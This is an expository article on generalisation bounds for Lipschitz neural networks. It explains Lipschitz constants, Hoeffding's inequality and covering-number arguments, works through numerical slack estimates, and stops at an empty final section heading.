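# Generalisation bounds for Lipschitz neural networks

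## Training error, expected error and Lipschitz functions

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a model trained on a finite set of examples will perform on examples it has never seen. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, a field that began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). One family of bounds concerns Lipschitz neural networks, whose output changes by at most L times the change in their input, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A function that cannot change quickly must give similar outputs for a training example and its close neighbours, so success on the training examples ought to carry over to the points around them. The usefulness of the resulting bound depends on the number of training examples, the size of L and the dimension of the input.

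### The learning problem

A neural network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a prediction. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation. Training adjusts the weights until predictions match known labels $y$.

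The standard theory assumes that an unknown probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$ generates the data, and that the training sample consists of N pairs drawn independently from $P$, so the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). It makes no assumptions about the shape of $P$, so the input need not even determine the label. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, a person 1.80 metres tall could be a man or a woman, so any rule that predicts sex from height will sometimes err, however much data it is trained on.

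A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on each mistake. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels the absolute loss $|f(x) - y|$ and the squared loss $(f(x) - y)^2$ are common. Averaging the loss over the sample gives the training error, and averaging it over the whole distribution gives the expected error:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

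We can compute $\hat R(f)$ from the data, but not $R(f)$, because $P$ is unknown. The difference $R(f) - \hat R(f)$ is the generalisation gap.

Terminology varies. Many authors call the two averages "empirical risk" and "population risk". "Generalisation error" is used less consistently. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, use it for the gap itself, while Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use it for the largest gap over all the functions under consideration.

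A classifier can have a small gap between its training error and its expected error and still perform badly. One that flips a coin between two classes is wrong about half the time on the training sample and half the time on new data, so its gap is close to zero. To show that a classifier performs well, we need a low training error and a reason to believe that the expected error is close to it.

### Zero training error without learning

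Low training error gives no such reason by itself, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf have a neat example of why. Let inputs fall uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the true label be −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. Now take the classifier

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x = x_i \text{ for some training point } x_i,\\ +1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A classifier that memorises the training set returns the stored label at each training point and +1 everywhere else. Its training error is 0. But a fresh input almost never coincides with a stored one, so the classifier almost always returns +1, which is wrong on the left half of the interval. Its expected error is therefore 1/2, the same as guessing. Both errors stay the same even with a million samples.

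The values of this function at the training points give no information about its values anywhere else. Any guarantee therefore requires restricting training to a set of functions that excludes ones like this, for example by capping the Lipschitz constant.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest L for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x',$$

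where the bars denote a length, ordinarily the Euclidean one. In one dimension L is the steepest slope. The line $3x$ has $L = 3$, and $|x|$ has $L = 1$ despite its corner. The curve $x^2$ has $L = 2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 but $L = 20$ on the interval from 0 to 10, so the constant depends on the domain as well as the formula. And $\sqrt{x}$ has no finite constant on any interval starting at 0, because its slope there grows without limit. For differentiable functions of several variables the length of the gradient replaces the slope: on a convex domain L equals the largest gradient length, a standard fact that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include in their survey.

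A small network shows how this works with layers. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and has Lipschitz constant 1. Take one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(2x) - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 2).$$

When $x$ is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the left-hand unit is on and the output is $2x$. Above 1, both are on, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at 2. The steepest slope is 2, so $L = 2$.

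One can also bound the constant layer by layer, since the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The input layer turns a step of size 1 into the vector (2, 2), of length $\sqrt 8$. The output layer, with weights 1 and −1, can stretch a vector by at most $\sqrt 2$. The product is 4, twice the true value, because the output layer cancels the direction that the input layer stretches most. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that, in general, the product need not be the smallest constant of the composition, even when each factor is the smallest for its own part.

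Suppose the memorising classifier returns a real number whose sign gives the class. To return −1 at a stored point 0.3 and +1 at 0.3001, the function must climb by 2 over a distance of 0.0001, which requires an L of at least 20,000. The original classifier has isolated jumps, so it has no finite L. If we impose $L \le 10$, a value of −1 at 0.3 forces the function to stay negative everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The stored label then determines the predicted class throughout that interval, where −1 happens to be the right class.

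A lower L makes the training error a more reliable estimate of the expected error, but it can make the training error larger. If the sample also contains 0.45 with label −1 and 0.51 with label +1, no function with $L \le 10$ can return exactly those two values, since that takes a slope of about 33.

### Lipschitz in what?

Papers attach the word "Lipschitz" to three different relationships, sometimes with the same letter L for each.

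The definition above fixes the weights and treats the network as a function of its input. We can also fix the input and measure how far the output moves when the weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, where $\theta$ is the list of all weights. The two Lipschitz constants can differ. For the one-weight network $f_w(x) = wx$ on inputs between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant is $|w|$ with respect to the input and 1 with respect to the weight.

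The Lipschitz constant of a network's output with respect to its weights matters for counting how many meaningfully different networks an architecture contains. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) gives a typical formula for this constant, for ReLU networks with all weights between −1 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. With ten inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units, the constant is $2 \times 11 \times 101 = 2222$, so changing every weight by at most 0.001 changes the output by at most about 2.2.

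Proofs often need both constants. *Learning to Infer* (2026) tracks a disturbance in the weights through a chain of modules, which requires each module's constant in its input to bound how much a disturbance from earlier modules can grow. Distinguishing the constants is useful elsewhere too. In *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) construct an estimator with the same constant in the input as the target function, regardless of the sample size, and prove a separate theorem about its stability in its parameters.

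The remaining use of "Lipschitz" describes the loss as a function of the prediction. A loss is K-Lipschitz if changing the prediction changes the loss by at most K times as much. The absolute loss has $K = 1$. The squared loss has no finite K in general, but $K = 4$ if predictions and labels all lie between −1 and 1. The 0-1 loss has no finite K because it jumps at the decision boundary. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) states a generalisation theorem for "an L-Lipschitz loss function", where L is a property of the loss and does not measure how steep the network is.

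Generalisation bounds combine the constant of the network in its input with the constant of the loss, because what gets averaged is the loss. Two steps do it. Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ moves the prediction by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, and the loss moves by at most K times that:

$$|\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(x'), y)| \le K\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If the label moves as well, it adds a term of its own. Nguwi and Privault work with a 1-Lipschitz loss, a 1-Lipschitz activation and a network with two weight matrices $v$ and $w$, and obtain

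$$|\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(x'), y')| \le \|v\|_F \|w\|_F\,|x - x'| + |y - y'|,$$

where $\|v\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $v$. The product of the two matrix sizes stands in for L as an upper limit. With $K = 1$, a common convention, the loss inherits the network's constant unchanged.

### The form of the guarantee

The guarantees at issue share one shape. Fix L in advance and consider the Lipschitz class: all bounded functions on the input domain with Lipschitz constant at most L, whether or not a given network can compute them. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

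$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \mathrm{slack}(N, d, L, \delta).$$

Hong and colleagues write the schematic version with a single "generalization term" in place of the slack. Petersen and Zech's definition is stricter because the same slack must work for every distribution $P$, limit the gap in both directions, and shrink to zero as the sample grows.

The guarantee holds for every $f$ in the class at once, so it covers whichever function training picks after seeing the data. For a single function chosen before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expectation, would be enough.

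More samples shrink the slack. A larger $L$ increases it, since steeper functions can fit the sample more closely and still have large errors between the points. Extra samples help more slowly when the dimension $d$ is high, because most of the space is then far from any sample. In Nguwi and Privault's results, the average size of the gap on test data not used in training falls like $N^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension. Without that independence, their bound falls only like $N^{-1/(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output dimensions.

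The number $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and the probability is over the draw of the training sample. If a thousand teams each collect their own $N$ examples from the same $P$ and train their own network, then with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at most 50 of them will have a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. A team cannot tell from its own sample whether it is one of these. $R(f)$ measures how often the network errs on new inputs, so $\delta = 0.05$ does not mean that the network is right on 95% of them.

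The same slack works for every distribution, including those with regions the sample hardly touches. Petersen and Zech explain why with an example about coffee. Someone who learns to predict quality from coffees they have tasted, and who never buys any costing less than a euro, will know nothing about cheap coffee. That ignorance hardly adds to the expected error, because the same habit will keep them from buying cheap coffee in the future.

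### What has to be true

The expected error is an average over the distribution that produced the training sample. If the network is used on data from a different distribution, the inequality still holds, but it doesn't bound the expected error on that data.

Samples can just as easily fail to be independent. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider independence a safe assumption for handwritten digits from many different writers, but badly violated in drug discovery, where compounds are expensive to test and chemists choose them carefully. Overlapping windows cut from one time series are also not independent, since neighbouring windows share most of their data. Petersen and Zech acknowledge in a footnote that real samples typically do not satisfy the assumption.

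Inputs and loss must also be bounded in some way. Suppose one case in a million has a loss of a million. That case alone adds 1 to the expected error, yet a sample of 10,000 will miss it about 99 times in 100. The Lipschitz condition helps rule out such extreme losses. If no two inputs are further apart than $B$, the diameter of the domain, then a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot vary by more than $L B$, and for a fixed label the loss cannot vary by more than $K L B$. Nguwi and Privault keep inputs and labels within distance 1 of the origin, so with the Lipschitz conditions they need no separate limit on the loss.

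Finally, we need to know L, or at least an upper bound on it. We usually cannot find the exact value for a trained network, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds instead.

A value of $L$ is hard to interpret without the units of the input. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the same classifier's $L$ by 255 and multiplies the diameter $B$ of the domain by 255. The product $LB$ doesn't change, so it is the right quantity to compare. The output of a network with $L = 100$ on a domain of diameter 0.01 can vary by at most 1, while the bound for a network with $L = 2$ on a domain of diameter 10 is 20.

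The choice of norm also matters. For the sum of the coordinates, $x_1 + \dots + x_d$, on the unit cube, $L$ is $\sqrt d$ if distance is Euclidean, $d$ if it is the largest coordinate difference, and 1 if it is the sum of the coordinate differences. The cube's diameter $B$ changes to compensate, so $LB$ equals $d$ each time. But for the function $x_1$, $L$ is 1 under all three norms while the diameters are still $\sqrt d$, 1 and $d$, so $LB$ depends on the norm. A bound therefore has to specify its norm. The difficulty of computing $L$ also depends on the norm. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for ReLU networks with no negative weights after the input layer, one norm allows an efficient algorithm, while for another the known results guarantee efficiency only when $d$ is small.

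L also depends on the scale of the output, and for classifiers this is the most common way it misleads. Dividing every output of a network by its L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions, since the largest score is still the largest. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. So $L = 1$ does not prevent memorisation when error is measured by the 0-1 loss, which ignores how large the outputs are.

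A Lipschitz loss depends on the scale of the network's outputs. The hinge loss $\max(0, m - y f(x))$, with labels ±1, is positive for any correct answer whose output falls short of a margin $m$. With $m = 1$, a network whose outputs have shrunk to ±0.001 has a loss of almost 1 per example even if every decision is right. Lowering $m$ to 0.001 and rescaling the loss to match would remove this loss, but it would also raise the loss's Lipschitz constant $K$ to 1000, returning the product $K L$ to its value before the outputs shrank. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes the same trade explicit for the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the outputs by a "temperature" $T$ changes the network's Lipschitz constant from $L$ to $L/T$, so the paper drops the temperature from the loss and includes it in $L$.

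## How concentration and covering bound the gap

Two facts bound the gap between training loss and expected loss. The average of many independent losses is usually close to its expectation, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large deviation. A finite list of functions can also approximate the whole Lipschitz class to any chosen accuracy, and a counting argument gives the number of functions needed.

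### One function, fixed in advance

Take a loss between 0 and 1, and a function $f$ that someone wrote down before seeing any data. Its losses on the N training samples are independent random numbers, each with expectation $R(f)$, and the training error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its expectation. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of bounded variables. For an average of N losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

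$$P\big(R(f) - \hat R(f) \ge t\big) \le e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $Z_i$ be $R(f)$ minus the loss on sample $i$, so that $Z_i$ has expectation 0, and pick any $\lambda > 0$. The gap reaches $t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda(Z_1 + \dots + Z_N)}$ reaches $e^{\lambda N t}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its expectation divided by $a$. Since the samples are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and the probability is at most

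$$e^{-\lambda N t}\; \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z_1}] \cdots \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z_N}].$$

A standard lemma bounds each expectation by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, where the 8 arises because a variable on an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4. The exponent is then at most $-\lambda N t + N\lambda^2/8$, which equals $-2Nt^2$ when $\lambda = 4t$.

Setting $e^{-2Nt^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the slack. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

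$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. For N = 10,000 and $\delta = 0.05$ the square root is 0.012. Bounding the gap in both directions replaces $1/\delta$ by $2/\delta$ and raises the figure to 0.0136. The input dimension $d$ does not appear, because $f$ and the loss have already turned each sample into a single number before any averaging takes place.

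Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived bounds that depend on little more than the range of each variable. They had "considerable impact" on probability and statistics and were not improved until 1995, according to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*. The bounds are loose when errors are rare. If a classifier errs on 3% of inputs, its average 0-1 loss over 10,000 samples has a standard deviation of only 0.0017, so an allowance of about 0.003 would be enough. Hoeffding's allowance is 0.012 because it must also cover the worst case, in which the losses vary as much as fair coin flips.

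### Test sets and training sets

A held-out test set meets the condition of the inequality. If a network is trained on one set of samples, frozen, and then tested on 10,000 others, the test samples had no influence on it, so relative to them it is a function fixed in advance. With 95% confidence, its expected loss is at most its average test loss plus 0.012, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

The test-set bound is much tighter than any bound for the whole Lipschitz class, and it is the better choice for judging only how good one finished network is. But it requires samples that were not used in training, and it weakens if someone repeatedly uses the same test set to choose between networks. It also doesn't explain why a low training error should carry over to new inputs, which bounds based on the Lipschitz constant are meant to do.

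Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training error of a trained network, because training chooses the function using the same data. For a function fixed in advance with an expected error of 1/2, the inequality gives a probability of at most $e^{-5000}$ of making no mistakes on 10,000 random examples. The memorising classifier has the same expected error but never makes a mistake on its training set. This does not contradict the inequality, because each training set produces its own memorising function, which is chosen to fit that set.

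Much milder selection can also make the bound fail too often. *Generalization* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on the theory of neural networks, gives the example of taking 100 randomly initialised networks and, instead of training them, keeping the one that best fits the data. Suppose that there are 100 samples and that all 100 networks are guessing between two classes, with independent mistakes. For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality gives a slack of 0.122 if the bound may fail at most 5% of the time. The best of the 100 networks will typically get about 37 or 38 samples wrong. In roughly 45% of cases it gets 37 or fewer wrong, and the bound then fails because the network's training error plus 0.122 is below its true expected error of 0.5.

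### Finitely many functions

The repair is to make sure that the inequality holds for all the candidates together. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If we fix $M$ functions in advance, the probability that any of them has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $M e^{-2Nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and for all $M$ functions at once,

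$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The guarantee now covers any choice among the $M$ functions, even one made after seeing the data. For the 100 guessing networks, the slack rises from 0.122 to 0.195. The guarantee fails only if some network gets 30 or fewer samples wrong, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

The slack depends on the number of functions $M$ only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as $M$ increases. With 10,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the slack is 0.012 for one function, 0.029 for a million and 0.108 for $10^{100}$. The bound stops being useful when $\log M$ is comparable to $N$. For example, there are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ samples with two classes, and a list of $2^N$ functions has a slack of at least 0.59 however large $N$ is, which is more than the error rate of guessing.

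### Counting Lipschitz functions

The Lipschitz class contains every constant function, so it is infinite and we cannot apply the union bound to it directly. But the union bound is very loose for functions that nearly coincide. If two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input, and the loss has Lipschitz constant K in the prediction, then their losses differ by at most $K\varepsilon$ on every sample, and so do their training errors and expected errors. So it is enough to bound the gap for a finite list of functions, provided that every member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of a function on the list. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number of the class.

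The idea goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. The ε-entropy of a set is the logarithm of its covering number. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* explains that, in base 2, this is the number of bits needed to specify a member of the set to accuracy $\varepsilon$. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov was motivated by the question of whether compositions of simpler functions could represent functions of three or more variables.

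For Lipschitz functions, a grid is enough to construct a cover. The construction here follows Sato (2025), *Solving the Cold Start Problem on One's Own as an End User*, a paper on recommender systems that uses the same count. Let the inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with Euclidean distance, and let the functions take values between 0 and 1 and have Lipschitz constant at most L.

Cut each side of the cube into $s$ equal pieces, which makes $s^d$ small cells. The diagonal of a cell is $\sqrt d / s$, so within one cell a function from the class varies by at most

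$$\varepsilon = \frac{L\sqrt d}{s}.$$

In each cell, $f$ stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of the midpoint between its largest and smallest values there. Rounding this midpoint to the nearest multiple of $\varepsilon$ moves it by at most another $\varepsilon/2$. The step function equal to the rounded midpoint on each cell is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

How many step functions can this procedure produce? In the starting cell there are at most $1/\varepsilon + 2$ possible values. Then move to a neighbouring cell. The two cells share a face, and $f$ has only one value at any point of that face. Both midpoints lie within $\varepsilon/2$ of that value, hence within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and after rounding they are either equal or one step apart. So the new cell has only three possible values: the old one, one step up, or one step down. We can reach every cell by a path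 of neighbours, which gives at most $(1/\varepsilon + 2) \cdot 3^{s^d - 1}$ step functions, or

$$\log M \le \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + 2\Big) + (s^d - 1)\log 3, \qquad s = \frac{L\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a fixed dimension this is of order $(L/\varepsilon)^d$, which is largely determined by the number of cells. If we ignored the neighbours and let every cell take any of the $1/\varepsilon + 2$ values, $\log M$ would increase only by a factor of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

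With $L = 1$ on the unit interval and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, there are 10 cells, 11 starting values and 9 steps. This gives $11 \times 3^9 = 216{,}513$ functions, so 18 bits are enough to describe any function in the class to within 0.1. In two dimensions, the same accuracy requires a grid of 15 by 15 cells and about $10^{108}$ functions. In three dimensions it requires about $10^{2783}$ functions, and in ten dimensions the number of functions has more than 500 trillion digits.

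The step functions jump at cell boundaries, so they aren't Lipschitz, and some may slightly exceed 1, so we cap those at 1. Hoeffding's inequality still applies because it only requires functions fixed in advance whose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the list depends on $L$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the data.

No construction could make the list much shorter. We can cut the cube into cells with sides slightly longer than $4\varepsilon/L$ and place in each cell either nothing or a cone of slope $L$ that rises from zero at the edge to a peak just over $2\varepsilon$ high. Every combination of choices is a function in the class, as long as the peaks stay below 1. Any two combinations differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ at some peak, so no single function can be within $\varepsilon$ of both. Since there are about $(L/4\varepsilon)^d$ cells, any list needs at least about $2^{(L/4\varepsilon)^d}$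 functions, so the exponent $d$ comes from the Lipschitz class itself.

### Domains that are not cubes

Real inputs rarely fill a cube. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves the count for any bounded, connected region, using a tree instead of the grid. Let $B$ be the diameter of the region, and suppose the functions take values between −1 and 1.

We choose points in the region so that no two are closer than $r = \varepsilon/(8L)$ and every location is within $r$ of some chosen point. By a volume argument, there are at most $(1 + 16LB/\varepsilon)^d$ such points. We link two points whenever the balls of radius $r$ around them intersect. Since the region is connected, the resulting graph is also connected, so it has a spanning tree.

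Linked points are at most $2r$ apart, so a function in the class changes by at most $2Lr = \varepsilon/4$ between them. Round its values at the points to multiples of $\varepsilon/4$. Each rounding moves a value by at most $\varepsilon/8$, so the rounded values at linked points differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, which is two steps in either direction. Starting from a root with at most $2 + 8/\varepsilon$ possible values, each further point has five. Two functions with the same rounded values at all the points can differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ anywhere, so one representative from each group makes a cover, and

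$$\log M \le \log\!\Big(2 + \frac{8}{\varepsilon}\Big) + (\log 5)\Big(1 + \frac{16LB}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d.$$

Unlike the step functions, the representatives are themselves Lipschitz, but the constants are much worse. For $L = 1$ on the unit interval and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this formula gives a $\log M$ of about 260, compared with 12 for the grid. The wider range of values explains very little of the difference.

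The grid count also applies to any set of inputs inside the cube, even one in several pieces. A theorem of McShane, which More and colleagues use elsewhere in their proof, extends any Lipschitz function from a subset of the cube to the whole cube without raising L. Clipping the extended function at 0 and 1 keeps its values in that range. The count is an upper limit, and it can be far too high for data that occupy only a thin part of the cube.

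### From the count to the slack

Now let $f$ be any function in the Lipschitz class, including one that training has chosen after seeing the data, and let $g$ be a function on the list within $\varepsilon$ of it. Suppose the sample is one of those on which the union bound holds for the whole list. Then

$$R(f) \;\le\; R(g) + K\varepsilon \;\le\; \hat R(g) + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}} + K\varepsilon \;\le\; \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}} + 2K\varepsilon.$$

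We exchange $f$ for $g$ in the expected error, apply the finite bound to $g$, and exchange $g$ for $f$ in the training error. Each exchange costs $K\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, then, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2K\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

We are free to choose $\varepsilon$, as long as we do so before seeing the data. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the approximation accurate but the list long, while a large one does the opposite. Take $K = 1$ and put $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ in place of $\log M$, leaving out constants that depend only on $d$. The two terms are then of the same size when

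$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(L/\varepsilon)^d}{N}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon^{d+2} = \frac{L^d}{N}, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon = L^{d/(d+2)}\, N^{-1/(d+2)}.$$

The slack is of the same order as this $\varepsilon$, plus Hoeffding's term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, which is usually much smaller. If the loss has a different Lipschitz constant $K$, then $KL$ replaces $L$.

The formula is easier to interpret as $(L^d/N)^{1/(d+2)}$. If we divide the unit cube into cells of side $1/L$, the distance over which the function can change by 1, we get $L^d$ cells. The average number of samples per cell is then $N/L^d$, and the slack depends only on this number and on $d$. Doubling $L$ multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$, so we need $2^d$ times as many samples to keep the slack the same. Halving the slack at a fixed $L$ takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many samples, which is 8 times as many in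 one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input coordinates, the factor is about $10^{925}$.

Petersen and Zech prove a general theorem of the same form for any class with a finite covering number, setting $\varepsilon = N^{-\alpha}$ for an exponent $\alpha$ that the reader can choose. They take $\alpha = 1/2$ when they apply it to covers of a network's weights. For the Lipschitz class in two or more dimensions, that choice would make $\log M$ grow like $N^{d/2}$, which is at least as fast as $N$, so the slack would never shrink. The slack goes to zero for any $\alpha$ below $1/d$, and the balance above corresponds to $\alpha = 1/(d+2)$.

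Sato derives the exponent $1/(d+2)$ in a different setting, where a user of a new streaming service has to choose which titles to rate so that the service learns their existing tastes, and N is the number of ratings. But the exponent comes from this method of proof, not from the Lipschitz class, because a finer use of the same covering numbers gives $N^{-1/d}$ for $d \ge 3$.

### Explicit numbers

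Asymptotic formulas omit constants, so we work through one case with numbers. Let the input, prediction and label each be a single number between 0 and 1, and use the absolute loss, for which $K = 1$. Take $L = 1$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

Suppose we cut the interval into 64 cells, so that $\varepsilon = 1/64$. There are at most 66 starting values and 63 steps with three options each, so $\log M$ is at most $4.2 + 69.2 = 73.4$, or about $10^{32}$ functions. Adding $\log 20 = 3.0$ gives 76.4. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.062. The two exchanges add $2/64 = 0.031$, so the slack is 0.093.

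Using 64 cells is close to the best possible choice. With 8 cells, the list is short, but the exchanges alone add 0.25 to the slack, which comes to 0.28. With 1,000 cells, the exchanges add almost nothing, but the list is so long that the slack is still 0.24.

So a network with $L \le 1$ and a training error of 0.05 has an expected error of at most 0.143, with 95% confidence. The slack is 0.093, compared with 0.012 for a test set of the same size. It is larger because the bound has to cover every function in the class, but in one dimension it is tolerable. Raising $L$ to 10 roughly doubles the slack, to 0.20. For large $L$ the one-dimensional slack is about $1.95\,(L/N)^{1/3}$, which falls below 1 only when there are more than seven samples for every interval of length $1/L$. The real-valued memorising classifier needed an $L$ of at least 20,000. With 10,000 samples, that leaves at most half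 a sample per interval, so the bound is vacuous.

The bound is much worse in higher dimensions. The table uses the same loss, $\delta$ and $L = 1$ on the unit cube, with the best number of cells in each case.

| Input dimension | Slack, N = 10,000 | Slack, N = 1,000,000 | Samples for a slack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.020 | 8 thousand |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.092 | 700 thousand |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 66 million |
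| 5 | above 1 | 0.68 | 650 billion |
| 10 | above 1 | above 1 | $10^{22}$ |

Since the loss cannot exceed 1, a slack above 1 is uninformative. A sharper proof would lower these figures, but better constants will not make the method practical for photographs, because it already needs $10^{22}$ samples in ten dimensions.

The uniform bound also shows how close training can come to the best function available. Let $\hat f$ have the smallest training error in the class and $f^*$ the smallest expected error. *Generalization* splits the difference between their expected errors into three parts:

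$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R(\hat f) - \hat R(f^*)\big] + \big[\hat R(f^*) - R(f^*)\big].$$

In the one-dimensional case, the uniform bound limits the first bracket to 0.093. The middle bracket is at most 0, because no function in the class has a lower training error than $\hat f$. The last bracket concerns a function that depends on the distribution but not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single function bounds it by 0.012. Each of these two bounds fails with probability at most 5%, so with probability at least 90% the expected error of $\hat f$ is within 0.105 of that of the best Lipschitz function, whose own error depends on the problem.

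### Labels, architecture and training

The proof uses no property of the labels except their range. We covered the functions $f$, and replacing $f$ with $g$ changes the loss by at most $K\varepsilon$ for every label $y$. The bound therefore holds even if the labels are noisy, jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring inputs, or are unrelated to the inputs.

Suppose each label is 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin. Under the absolute loss, every function then has an expected error of 1/2, because its distances to 0 and to 1 add up to 1. In the one-dimensional case above, it follows that with 95% confidence no function with $L \le 1$ has a training error below 0.407. The guarantee holds even though the network is useless, which is clear from its high training error. More and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse, inferring a large $L$ from a low training error on noisy labels, to obtain their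 result on errors under small shifts of the input.

The proof also does not depend on layers or weights. The class includes every network whose outputs stay in range and whose Lipschitz constant is at most L, regardless of its depth or how its weights were set. More and colleagues note that the number of parameters does not enter their version directly, and Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, use the same independence to reach a conclusion about networks of any architecture. By contrast, a cover of the space of weights grows with the number of weights. The weakness of the architecture-free count is that the list includes approximations to every function in the class. The slack is therefore as large as if training might pick any of them, although no training run would produce most of them.

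The 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant K, so classification bounds usually use the ramp loss instead, which *Generalization* includes. With labels ±1 and a margin $\gamma > 0$, the ramp loss is 1 when $y f(x) \le 0$, falls linearly to 0 as $y f(x)$ rises to $\gamma$, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/\gamma$. It is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the expected error rate. Its average on the training set is at most the fraction of samples that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by less than $\gamma$. With one input, $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 samples, the expected error rate is at most that fraction plus 0.20.

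The slack depends on the product $KL = L/\gamma$, so shrinking the outputs and the margin by the same factor does not reduce it, as with the hinge loss. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, express the same relationship by interpreting $1/L$ as the size of a margin.

The argument so far requires fixing L before seeing the data, but in practice people train the network first and then find its L. The union bound handles this too. We state one guarantee for each of $L = 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$, with failure probabilities $\delta/2, \delta/4, \delta/8$ and so on, which add up to at most $\delta$. All the guarantees then hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and we can apply the one for the first power of two above the network's constant. For a network with $L = 700$, we use the eleventh guarantee, where $L = 1{,}024$. Its smaller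 failure probability adds 7.6 to $\log(1/\delta)$, which is negligible next to a $\log M$ in the thousands, and rounding L up less than doubles the slack.

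## The exact rate at which the slack vanishes

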